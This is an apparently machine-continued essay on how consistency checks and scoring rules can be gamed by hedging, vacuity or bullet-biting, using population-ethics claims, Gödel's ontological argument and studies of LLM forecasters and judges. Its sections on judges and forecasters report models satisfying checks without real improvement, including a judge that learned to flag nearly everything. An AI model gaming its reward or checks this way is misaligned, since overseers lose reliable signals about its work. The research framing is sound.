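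An author can take the same shortcut in philosophy. If asked whether B is better than A, they could reply that B contains 200 people, that its total welfare is higher, and that philosophers disagree about how to compare populations. These statements are all true, but they don't answer the question. Chen and colleagues could fix their reward because they had a source to check claims against and could tell which answers were more relevant. Someone assessing philosophy can judge relevance in much the same way, but has no comparable source for checking the claims that matter most.

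### How raters treat uncertainty

Most training also includes a reward based on human preferences, which seems to discourage hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined human preference data used to train models and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, similarly favored answers with high stated confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

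This may help explain why language models are often overconfident. Pres and colleagues cite evidence that the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can get worse with reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses such rewards.

Rewarding models only for precision encourages them to say less, while rewarding them for matching human preferences or winning debates encourages them to sound sure. Combining these rewards would not necessarily produce a good balance. Raters who dislike "perhaps" and "it depends" penalize honest doubt along with evasion, so they would mark down the writer in Makinson's preface paradox for admitting that her book probably contains mistakes.

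A dislike of uncertain wording does not prevent vacuity either. A model can assert "B is better than A in some respect" without expressing any doubt. The statement would pass a consistency check and a fact check, and a rater who wasn't reading closely might take it for a firm answer.

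## Does automated consistency checking make these moves easier?

A consistency checker is a program or model that searches a set of claims for contradictions. It can show an author in seconds whether the claims pass, whereas training a model to produce answers that pass takes many rounds of reward. If the checker finds a conflict among the four population claims, the author can reword one of them, rerun the check, and repeat until the warning disappears.

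With a fast checker, an author quickly learns that weakening claim 4 removes the contradiction, but finding an independent argument for a critical level takes as long as before. If an assessor gives both repairs the same credit, most authors will presumably choose the quicker one. They won't have to search long, since 80 of the 81 patterns of accepting, rejecting and suspending judgment pass the check.

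### Repair as search

Computer scientists call a consistent selection of the claims a maximal consistent subset if adding any other claim on the list would create a contradiction. The claims left out form a minimal correction, which means that removing all of them restores consistency but removing only some of them does not. A solver like the one that checked the moral dilemmas can list both the subsets and the corrections.

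The population claims have four minimal corrections, each of which removes one claim. The list changes if the author also asserts a theory, because the theory adds conflicts and a correction has to remove at least one claim from every conflict. The total view conflicts directly with claim 4, and the view with a critical level of 5 conflicts with claim 1.

| Theory added to the four claims | Minimal corrections |
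|---|---|
| None | Claim 1, or 2, or 3, or 4 |
| Total view | Claim 4 alone, or the total view together with claim 1, 2 or 3 |
| Critical level of 5 | Claim 1 alone, or the critical-level view together with claim 2, 3 or 4 |

An author who looks for the smallest correction will drop claim 4 in one case and claim 1 in the other, even though nobody has learned anything about populations between the two cases and the author has only put a different theory on the list.

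The solver can't determine which claim is false, because it uses only the logical links between claims, and every maximal consistent subset satisfies those links equally well. Some solvers accept a weight for each claim and then find the correction that removes the least total weight. But someone has to supply the weights by judging how much confidence each claim deserves, which is what the author was trying to find out.

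Larger views give authors more freedom. A view with ten separate conflicts, each among four claims, has 4^10, or about a million, minimal corrections. Any claim that doesn't contradict itself belongs to at least one maximal consistent subset, so an author can always keep such a claim, however implausible, and use the solver to find which other claims to drop.

People and language models can also reword claims, and the smallest edit may be the worst one. Adding the three words "in every respect" to claim 4, "B is not better than A", makes it compatible with B being better overall. Defending a critical level requires a new theory, so a search that minimizes changes to the text will tend to find the qualification first.

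### Attack and repair

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) ran a loop of this kind on definitions. Philosophers have long tested definitions by looking for cases they get wrong and then repairing the definitions. A valid counterexample shows that a definition is inconsistent with a judgment about a case, so a person or model looking for counterexamples is checking consistency.

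Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. A language model described a realistic case that the definition would misclassify, another instance of the model revised the definition, and the process repeated. In the longest runs, models from three companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The models were told not to repair a definition by switching to a different concept, trivializing the definition or merely listing exceptions.

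Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 to 95 words. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, rated the definitions slightly more accurate after two rounds and found no further improvement after that. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48 to 9 percent. Despite the instructions, the longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases.

The definitions' accuracy ratings stopped rising, so better definitions probably don't explain why valid counterexamples became rarer. The attacking model had to supply a counterexample in every round, even when it couldn't find a good one, so by the end about nine in ten repairs addressed a problem that didn't exist.

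When Opus played both roles for ten rounds, 36 percent of the counterexamples were valid, compared with 21 percent in the mixed runs. Even so, the share fell from 69 percent at the start to between 17 and 30 percent in the later rounds. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs didn't help. In definitions of *expert*, the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per run, which suggests that each repair dealt with the latest counterexample and undid earlier repairs.

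The judge also accepted too many counterexamples. Five people with philosophical training, including both authors, rated 60 counterexamples from separate runs in which Opus played alone. They accepted 32 percent on average, while Opus accepted 60 percent. For example, Opus accepted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of *game* that excluded it, but four of the five people thought that such play isn't a game. The five people also often disagreed with one another, and any two of them gave the same verdict on 57 to 78 percent of the cases.

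Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same conditions, and newer models may play it better. Most of the clauses the models added excluded or included something specific, so the result also doesn't show them making their definitions vacuous. It looks more like the overfitting Williamson warned about, where a theory gains a clause for every awkward case, and some of the awkward cases here weren't real.

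### Gödel's ontological argument

Computer checking has had more impressive results with an argument whose premises were already precise. The logician Kurt Gödel left a proof that God exists, written in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. He defined a God-like being as one that has every positive property, adopted axioms about positive properties, and derived that a God-like being necessarily exists. From 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo examined versions of the proof with automated theorem provers, programs that search for formal proofs.

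One of these programs discovered that the assumptions in Gödel's 1970 manuscript contradict one another. The trouble comes from his definition of an essence as a property that entails every property a thing has. He did not require the thing to have the essence itself. The contradiction then arises as follows:

1. Nothing can be different from itself. The property of being different from itself therefore entails every other property, because there can be no exceptions, and so it counts as an essence of everything.
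2. Gödel's definition says that a thing has necessary existence only if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence. Since nothing can be different from itself, nothing can have necessary existence.
3. But his axioms say that necessary existence is a positive property, and they imply that something could have any given positive property.

Decades before anyone published the contradiction, the logician Dana Scott circulated a version that adds the missing requirement, so he wasn't adjusting the argument to satisfy a checker. A program has since confirmed that his assumptions are consistent.

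Another problem with Scott's version is that it implies that everything true is necessarily true, a result philosophers call modal collapse. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed this out in 1987, and the provers later confirmed it. If it rained in Lima this morning, it could not have stayed dry. Roughly, a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains in Lima, its essence entails all its properties, and it exists necessarily, so the rain is necessary too.

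Some commentators think Gödel would have accepted modal collapse. Others changed his assumptions to avoid it. Gödel's axioms imply that for every property, either it or its negation is positive. C. Anthony Anderson allowed for neither to be positive, and he let a God-like being have some properties that it could have lacked. Melvin Fitting instead applied "positive" to the collection of things that have a property, rather than to the property itself. Checks with the provers confirmed that modal collapse no longer follows in either variant, and Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor found that the two are closely related, although they look quite different.

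Anderson was trying to avoid an unwelcome result, which is a reason for suspicion, and his change weakens an axiom, as a hedge would. But the change has independent support. Neither being left-handed nor not being left-handed seems to be a positive property, and someone could notice this without having heard of modal collapse. The revised argument also still concludes that a God-like being necessarily exists, so it addresses the original question, and by these standards the repair isn't cheap.

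The computer work has improved our knowledge of which assumptions imply which conclusions, but the number of consistent variants is not evidence for their conclusion. An author who is free to choose axioms can prove anything, if necessary by taking the conclusion as an axiom.

A version that Benzmüller published in 2020 illustrates this. It uses three axioms:

1. Being different from oneself is not a positive property.
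2. If everything with a positive property has some other property, whether necessarily or merely as things are, the other property is also positive.
3. Having every property in any collection of positive properties is itself positive.

Being God-like is positive by axiom 3. Suppose nothing were God-like. Then everything God-like would be different from itself, because there would be no God-like things to be exceptions. Being different from oneself would then be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. So something is God-like, and the same reasoning works in every possible case.

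This version avoids modal collapse and is much easier to evaluate. Under Axiom 2, if wisdom is positive and every wise being happens to be left-handed, then left-handedness is positive too. Few people would accept that unless they already wanted the conclusion. The simplification makes the argument look weaker to a skeptic, but it is progress because readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

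### A forecaster that knows nothing

Checks that do more than look for contradictions can make hedging harder. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent when nobody can verify the answers themselves. This suits forecasts, because the outcome may be years away. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten such checks, each based on a law of probability.

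The obvious hedge is to give every question a probability of 0.5. A more careful one is to treat each basic question as a separate fair coin toss and calculate the other probabilities from that. The chance that two basic events both happen is then 0.25, and the chance that at least one happens is 0.75. Applying five of the checks to the two hedges gives these results, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

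| Requirement | 0.5 for everything | Separate fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(¬A) = P(certain event) = 1 | 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A∨B) + P(A∧B) | 1 = 1 | 1 = 1 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A∧B) | 0.25 ≠ 0.5 | 0.25 = 0.25 |
| P(A∨B) = P(A) + P(¬A∧B) | 0.5 ≠ 1 | 0.75 = 0.75 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A∧B) = P(A∧B∧C) | 0.125 ≠ 0.5 | 0.125 = 0.125 |

Answering 0.5 to everything also passes the other five checks, so it passes seven of the ten. Paleka and colleagues note that this answer passes some of their checks, but they expect passing a variety of them to be difficult without a consistent picture of the world. The coin forecaster passes all ten with a consistent picture that contains no information, and it only has to understand "and", "or", "not" and "given". On every basic question, the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome is 0.25, which is the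 score for random guessing.

Checks that use the subject matter would catch this forecaster too, because three candidates for one office can't each have a 50 percent chance of winning. But the forecaster could respond by giving each a one-third chance.

Adding checks never rules out uninformed answers, because probabilities pass every possible consistency check if they come from dividing a total weight of 1 among the possible cases. The weights can simply be equal. An author who gives equal weight to the 15 possible combinations of true and false for the population claims will be 7/15, or about 47 percent, confident in each claim, and can answer any number of follow-up questions consistently without having thought about welfare at all.

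Paleka and colleagues also automated the repair. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. A trader could then profit for certain by betting against the forecaster. The program finds the consistent probabilities that guarantee the trader the largest profit, here about 0.45 and 0.55, and uses them as the new forecast. They applied it to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used in the repair, but not reliably so on other checks. They also did not become reliably more accurate, which is unsurprising because the repair averages the model's existing answers and adds no information about the event.

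Consistency was more informative about accuracy among unrepaired forecasters. Violations of the third requirement in the table, measured by the trader's guaranteed profit, correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the first requirement, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Automated repair had produced its largest gains on that first requirement, so the easiest check to satisfy was an unreliable guide to accuracy.

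These correlations come from a small group of models and arise partly because better models do better on both measures, but they do suggest that a demanding check can be a useful test. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks might learn to satisfy them without forecasting better, and suggest having an opponent invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. Such an opponent would soon expose a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything, but if it could test only for consistency, it could never expose a forecaster with equal weights, because that forecaster's answers are consistent.

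### Can a judge earn its reward by being unsure?

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests the consistency of models that judge other models. A judge reads a user's request and an AI system's response and decides whether the response violates any of 57 rules, which the researchers simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

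Each judge gave a verdict on whether a response violated any rule in the complete list, and also judged every rule in a separate call. The verdict on the list should be "yes" if any separate verdict is "yes", "unsure" if none is "yes" but at least one is "unsure", and otherwise "no". All six judges broke this requirement, in 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. They were usually more lenient with the complete list. In one scenario, a response gave melatonin doses for a child and said it would probably try the supplement. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this violated the rule against regulated advice when it judged that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all the rules.

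Liao and colleagues then trained one of the judges, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 4 family, to make its overall verdicts match its separate ones. They first had the original model judge each rule twice and estimated the probability that each overall verdict was the consistent one, which served as the main reward. For "unsure", this is the probability that no separate verdict is "yes" minus the probability that all of them are "no".

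| Separate verdicts, two for each rule | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "unsure" | Reward for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "no" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One rule "unsure" both times, the rest "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One rule "unsure" once, the rest "no" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three rules "yes" once each, the rest "no" | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 |

So a noncommittal verdict can earn the full reward, but only if the model's separate verdicts were also noncommittal. The judge could earn up to 0.4 more for listing a verdict on every rule and giving an overall verdict that matched the list. Marking every rule "unsure" would earn this bonus on any scenario, but so would marking every rule "yes".

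Training reduced the Gemma judge's inconsistency from 71 to 38 percent of scenarios, and the judge continued to use all three verdicts. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also became much more consistent, but after training it almost always answered "yes" when asked whether a response violated any rule on the complete list. The list has 57 rules, including "Be warm" and "Be creative", so the model presumably thinks nearly every response violates at least one. The easy answer in this setting was to report a violation, and a check that looked only for an increase in "unsure" verdicts would have missed it.

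General hedging didn't earn a higher reward because the overall verdict was trained to match separate verdicts that the researchers had collected before training. Those separate verdicts could still be wrong, and Liao and colleagues say that training them to match the overall verdict would be equally valid. Consistency between the verdicts therefore doesn't establish whether the melatonin response broke the rule.

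They also kept the judge fixed and had a program revise the rules. One model amended the rules while another searched for scenarios on which a panel of judges would disagree. Amendments scored higher when the judges agreed more, and lost points for departing from the original intent. In the two best of ten runs, the revised rules turned 18 and 21 percent of new scenarios from inconsistent to consistent, and made only 4 percent inconsistent.

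Some amendments added content, as when "Respond appropriately to audio testing" became an instruction to confirm receipt briefly. Others added exemptions. One program run kept "No topic is off limits" but added that the response must not violate any other rule, so the principle can no longer conflict with the others. In the other run, "Do not lie" became a ban on factually incorrect information, except in fiction, so an honest mistake now violates the rule. Neither revised list was penalized for changing the original intent. The researchers considered both lists valid interpretations but insist that people should check such revisions.

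### Conflicts between hedged sentences

A solver needs precise formulas, but most philosophy is written in ordinary prose, with qualifications like "probably", "usually" and "in some sense". A language model can check prose directly, but it has to account for how these qualifications change a claim. For example, "B is probably better than A" contradicts "B is probably not better than A", at least if "probably" means more likely than not, but "lying is usually wrong" does not contradict "this lie is fine".

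Direct evidence on how well models handle such pairs is hard to find. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025. The kinds of consistency it describes include giving opposite answers to opposite statements, following chains of inference, answering paraphrases alike and applying the same moral values in different situations. It does not list consistency between hedged claims as a separate category. It reports that automatic measures often miss nuances of consistency and recommends combining them with human evaluation.

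The studies of definitions and judges show that models can find conflicts where there are none and miss real violations. In the first study, Opus accepted many counterexamples that trained people rejected. In the second, the judges missed violations when given a long list of rules, though they had found them when considering one rule at a time.

Some of the judges' stated reasoning suggests that qualifications contributed. In one example from Liao and colleagues, a user unhappy about their weight asked how to structure fasts lasting several days. The response gave a medical disclaimer and then a schedule. The Gemma judge classified this as regulated advice when given only that rule. When given the complete list, it found no violation, and its stated reasoning was that a disclaimer usually reduces the problem. The researchers chose such examples to illustrate leniency and didn't measure the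 effect of disclaimers, so this is only a hint.

If checkers do overlook conflicts between qualified sentences more often than conflicts between plain ones, hedging would remove some contradictions and hide others. False alarms could also encourage hedging, because an author may weaken one of two compatible claims if the checker keeps flagging them as contradictory.

### Which moves does checking expose?

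A program that checks only for contradictions among asserted claims makes hedging easier, because authors can see exactly when they have withdrawn enough claims to pass. A program that also derives what those claims entail makes hedging harder, but an author who withdraws all four population claims still passes.

A consistency check is more likely to expose a vacuous rereading when the argument is written in a formal language than when it is in prose. In a formal system, "better" is one symbol with one meaning, so an author who wants it to mean "better in some respect" has to introduce respects where readers can see them. A model that checks prose may interpret "better" in whatever way makes the view consistent, as a charitable human reader would.

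Automated checking makes bullet-biting easier to see, because a prover can derive consequences that the author never mentioned, such as modal collapse. A prover would also find a contradiction if a defender of the total view rejected the claim that adding people in torment can be an improvement. If the author accepts every consequence, the prover will find no contradiction, because it processes an absurd consequence like any other formula. It can flag the consequence only if someone has already specified that the formula is unacceptable, and the author then has reason to dispute that judgment.

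## How could a scoring rule make these moves costly?

A consistency checker can only apply the standards it is given. An assessor who wants to discourage hedging, vacuity and bullet-biting therefore has to add standards, such as credit for informative claims or a penalty for abandoning a judgment. Each added standard makes one of these moves less rewarding but also gives authors something new to exploit.

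### Paying for content

Hedging is cheap when an author loses nothing by saying less. In Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, the value of accepting an answer H is

P(H) − q·M(H).

P(H) is the inquirer's probability that H is true. M(H) is 1 for a tautology and falls as H rules out more, so the informational value of H is 1 − M(H). The weight on information is q, which Levi calls boldness and which runs from 0 to 1.

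The formula is a rescaled weighted average of two scores, one for truth and one for information. The truth score is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and the information score is 1 − M(H) in either case. Levi gives truth at least half the weight so that no false answer scores higher than a true one. In the formula, q is the weight on information divided by the weight on truth.

Suppose P(H) is 0.6 and M(H) is 0.25. Accepting H is worth 0.6 − 0.25q and accepting a tautology is worth 1 − q, so the tautology is worth more when q is below about 0.53. A contradiction is worth 0, because it is certainly false and leaves nothing open, so it is never worth more than the tautology.

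There are usually answers in between. Suppose exactly one of the four population claims is false, and an author puts the probability that it is claim 1 at 60 percent, claim 4 at 20 percent, claim 3 at 12 percent and claim 2 at 8 percent. If the four possibilities count equally for information, the values are as follows.

| Answer | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four is false | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
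| Claim 1, 3 or 4 is false | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Claim 1 or 4 is false | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claim 1 is false | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The best answer becomes more specific as q rises, because the author rules out any possibility whose probability is less than q times its M. At q = 0.6 that threshold is 0.15, so the author rules out claims 2 and 3 as the culprit and keeps claims 1 and 4. The rule therefore permits only as much hedging as the author's doubts justify at that level of boldness.

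### Whose probabilities?

Levi wrote the rule for inquirers deciding what to believe, who have no reason to lie to themselves about P(H). But an assessor scoring someone else's view needs a source for the probabilities.

If the author supplies the probabilities, the rule rewards overclaiming. With honest probabilities, the author who asserts that claim 1 is false, at q = 0.9, scores 0.38. If she adds a detail that halves both P and M, such as the exact welfare level that makes a life worth creating, her score drops to 0.19. But if she says she is certain, she scores 0.78 without the detail and 0.89 with it. She therefore does best by asserting the most specific theory she can think of and admitting no doubt.

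Using the assessor's own probabilities prevents this but rewards authors for agreeing with the assessor. A panel of informed people would be fairer. Levi allows for disagreement by using a set of probability functions and admitting any answer that comes out best on at least one of them. Suppose a second panelist has the same probabilities as our author, except that those for claims 1 and 4 are swapped. At q = 0.9, one panelist would reject claim 1 and the other claim 4. Both answers are admissible, and so is leaving the choice between them open, which is best on an even mixture of the two panelists' probabilities. Saying only that one of the four claims is false is not admissible. In a disputed field, the rule can therefore exclude complete silence about which claim is false without choosing between the main theories.

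Somebody also has to set M. Levi lets it depend on what the inquirer wants, such as simplicity, explanatory power or even fit with a political agenda. An author who controls M can make a favorite theory look very informative. A theory with a 5 percent probability survives even at maximum boldness if its M is 0.05 or less. The assessor therefore has to fix M, and the list of possible answers, before the author starts.

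Rewarding views for being informative does little to discourage bullet-biting. The total view ranks every pair of populations, so it gets full credit for information. An absurd consequence lowers the view's score only if P comes from people who find that consequence absurd.

### Credit for being nearly right

Levi never values a false answer above a true one, so a truism beats every false theory once the truth is known. This seems harsh for philosophy, where most detailed theories are probably false in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from physics. Someone who believes that the fundamental components of atoms are electrons, protons and neutrons is wrong, because protons and neutrons are made of quarks. But that person may be closer to the truth than someone who believes only that electrons either are or are not fundamental.

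Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is closer to the truth the more true consequences and the fewer false ones it has. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018) notes that this definition combines truth with information but has long been known to fail. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that on Popper's definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

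The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto instead starts with the distance between each possible answer and the true one. His measure subtracts two penalties from 1. One depends on how far the truth is from the nearest possibility that the claim allows, and the other on the total distance of all the possibilities it allows, as a fraction of the total for every possibility. Suppose the solar system might have had 6 to 10 planets. It has 8. With distances scaled so that the largest is 1, and equal weights on the two penalties, the scores are:

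| Claim about the number of planets | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 1.00 |
| 9 | no | 0.67 |
| Any number but 9 | yes | 0.58 |
| 6 to 10 | yes | 0.50 |
| 10 | no | 0.33 |

The tautology scores lower than "9", which is nearly right, and higher than "10", which is further off. "Any number but 9" also scores lower than "9", even though it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this last ranking as at least arguable.

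An assessor who used this measure would give authors a reason to risk a detailed theory. But the assessor would have to know the true answer to calculate the score. Niiniluoto instead averages the score over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, which again raises the question of whose probabilities to use.

Distance is also hard to define in philosophy. The total view is a critical-level view with the threshold set at 0, so its formula is very similar to that of the view with a threshold of 5, yet the two views give opposite verdicts on A and B. An author who could choose the measure of distance would choose whichever made the theory's likely errors look small.

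### A fixed list of questions

A simpler way to stop authors from leaving things out is to make them all answer the same questions. They might have to say which of A and B a government should bring about if it could choose either, and whether it is worse to add one person in torment or ten people at level 2. "B is better in some respect" wouldn't answer the first question, because it doesn't choose between A and B. The relevance rewards in factuality training served a similar purpose for single answers.

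Whoever writes the list of questions should keep some of them secret until the view is finished. Otherwise the author can add a clause to the view for each question, much as the models in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment added clauses to their definitions.

A bigger difficulty is that the list penalizes honest doubt. Frances's wise philosopher, who suspends judgment on a great many claims, would leave much of it blank, while a careless author who tossed a coin for each question would get full marks for completeness. Requiring consistent answers would rule out many of the sets produced by coin tosses, but some sets that nobody has reason to believe would still pass.

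The assessor could instead penalize wrong answers and let authors skip questions. In a simple scheme from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, believing a truth has a positive value, R, and believing a falsehood has a negative value, written here as −W. If skipping is worth 0, an author who is sure of an answer to degree p can expect to gain by giving it when p is greater than W/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 3, that threshold is 75 percent. Clifford would presumably set W very high compared with R, and James would set it lower. But the assessor can apply this rule only if they know which answers are wrong.

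### Rewarding honest probabilities

Authors could also answer each question with a probability instead of choosing between a firm answer and a blank. The assessor then needs a penalty whose expected value is lowest when authors report the probability they actually hold. One such penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For an author who is 60 percent sure that B is better than A, the expected penalties are as follows.

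| Probability stated | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60 percent | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90 percent | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100 percent | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the Brier score, the author does best by stating exactly 60 percent. A rule that rewards honesty in this way for every probability is called strictly proper. If the errors weren't squared, the author would do best by claiming certainty, so a small change to the formula can make it reward exaggeration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains several arguments for measuring inaccuracy with the Brier score, or with strictly proper rules more generally.

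Such rules also have a practical interpretation. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein considers the decisions a person might base on a probability. Under some natural assumptions, the person's average loss over those decisions is a proper scoring rule. A government that relied on an exaggerated probability about A and B would choose worse policies on average.

A strictly proper rule penalizes both overstated and understated confidence, but still rewards confidence that is well founded. An author who is 90 percent sure and says so has an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one who has no idea. The rule doesn't penalize vacuous claims, though, so authors who choose their own questions can fill the list with truisms and state 100 percent for each.

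The larger obstacle is again the answer key. Suppose the assessor uses an expert panel's verdict in place of the truth. An author who is 70 percent sure that B is better, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the panel will agree, now gets the best expected score by stating 20 percent. The rule still rewards honest probabilities, but they are probabilities that the panel will favor B, not that B is better.

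A more modest use is to score authors on related questions that do get answered. An author could state the probability that a theorem prover will find a contradiction in her axioms, or that within a month a critic will find a counterexample that a panel accepts. Her score would show whether she exaggerates about such things. It would be weaker evidence about her judgment of the theory itself, since someone who predicts critics well can still be bad at ethics.

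### A charge for reversing a judgment

A bullet-biter can answer every question on a list firmly and consistently, so the assessor needs another way to penalize absurd consequences. One way is to use anchors, which are judgments people record before they learn which theories are under discussion. The assessor then deducts points for each anchor that a view reverses, but deducts less if the author explains why the judgment was misleading.

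The faithfulness term in the formal model of reflective equilibrium is a penalty of this kind, but it treats dropping a judgment and reversing it as equally bad. Levi's work suggests treating them differently. An inquirer who adds a belief considers both the risk of error and the value of the information. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) explains that when an inquirer gives up a belief, only the lost information matters. Reversing a judgment means giving it up and then adding its opposite, so it should carry a larger penalty than just dropping it.

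Hedging should not be penalized too much more than reaching a conclusion. Suppose the assessor deducts 1 point for a reversal and s points for a suspension. An author who concludes that B is better reverses claim 4 and loses 1 point. An author who honestly has no view on claim 1 has to suspend another claim as well, and loses 2s points. If s is less than 0.5, hedging loses fewer points than reaching a conclusion. The assessor also has to check what the remaining claims imply, or an author could suspend claim 1 alone and lose only s points.

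Because of the impossibility theorems, a charge is informative only in comparison with what rival views would have to pay.

A scoring rule should penalize a view more for rejecting a firmly held judgment than for rejecting a hesitant guess. If authors report their own confidence, they can keep the penalties for later reversals small by claiming to be unsure of everything at the start, which is hedging at an earlier stage. Using other people's judgments avoids this problem, but the score then depends on whom the assessor asks.

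The refund needs a test too, since a language model can produce a plausible story about why almost any judgment reflects a bias. One possible test is to show the explanation to readers who don't know which theory it is meant to help, and ask them which of the recorded judgments it discredits. If the explanation is that people grasp large numbers poorly, the readers would probably pick the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion is false but not claim 4, so an author who reversed claim 4 would get no refund for it. Another is to ask for an equally good explanation of why the opposite judgment reflects a bias. If one is easy to produce, neither explanation deserves much credit.

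Anchors also encourage overfitting. An author who wants to avoid penalties can add an exception for every recorded judgment, a habit Williamson criticized. To discourage this, the assessor would have to reward simplicity as well, but simple theories are the most likely to have absurd consequences.

### The risk of conservatism

A penalty for reversing recorded judgments protects bad judgments as well as good ones. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham argued that sex between men did no harm that could justify punishing it. Most of his contemporaries would have found this absurd, so an assessor who scored him against their judgments would have penalized him heavily.

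One defense of a penalty for changing one's mind is that a change requires a reason in a way that keeping the same view does not. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson 2006) attributes a view like this to Levi, who followed the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that people don't have to justify their present beliefs to themselves but should be able to justify a change. However, Levi is talking about beliefs that a person does not doubt at all, and people do doubt many of their judgments about populations. Also, not having to justify a belief to oneself is different from having a reason that should persuade others.

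Levi's treatment of disagreement may be more useful here. Two people who want to inquire together, without assuming that either is right, can rely only on the beliefs they share and suspend judgment on the rest. An assessor comparing the total view with the critical-level view could likewise use only anchors that defenders of both accept. Neither side could then win by adding its favorite case to the list. This would discard information, since the disputed judgments may include the ones that matter most, and it would not remove a prejudice that both sides share.

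The rule gives reformers some protection if it reduces the penalty when they can independently explain the intuition they reject. Bentham traced the hostility he opposed to antipathy rather than to any harm, and people can examine that explanation without accepting utilitarianism. The penalty should also be small enough for a good argument to outweigh it. But nobody has a formula for setting it, and an assessor who shares the prejudice will probably underrate the argument.

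### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

All these rules score a view's claims. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion, especially in the context of a particular debate. The dataset contains 442 short texts that take a position on ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other topics, along with 951 critiques of them. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, though one of them rated almost every critique.

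The raters give each critique a score from 0 to 1 on the following:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness, or the share of the critique that is true
- clarity
- dead weight, meaning material that contributes nothing to the argument
- whether it sticks to a single issue
- overall quality, which starts from strength multiplied by centrality

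In one example, the position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 overall, since it is a fact about Aunt Dahlia that she has this belief. Another critique is that the moral assumption is in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs as well. It received between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

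To test agreement, several people independently rated 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their final ratings differed from the group average by about 0.06 on a weighted measure that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, differed by 0.17. Cooper and colleagues told the raters not to change a rating just because others disagreed, but long discussions can still produce agreement for social reasons. Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters had different intuitions about whether a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose government removed their legs, so the raters had reduced their dependence on intuitions but not eliminated it.

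Newer and larger models were generally better at ranking critiques, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The rubric deals well with hedging and vacuity in a critique. A critic who makes only weak claims can score 1 for correctness, but will get a low overall score because those claims do little damage. Complaining that a position ignores "nuanced complexities", without naming any, counts as dead weight. One small loophole is that writing "X may not hold" instead of "X is false" doesn't lower the score for strength and can raise the score for correctness.

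An assessor who rated positions by how well they survive such critiques would have trouble handling all three moves. When a position is ambiguous, raters mostly judge a critique against the plausible reading that it damages least. An author who leaves it unclear whether "better" means "better overall" would therefore be harder to refute. A hedged position also gives critics less to attack, and the objection that it says almost nothing would probably score poorly, because showing that a claim is a truism doesn't show that it is false.

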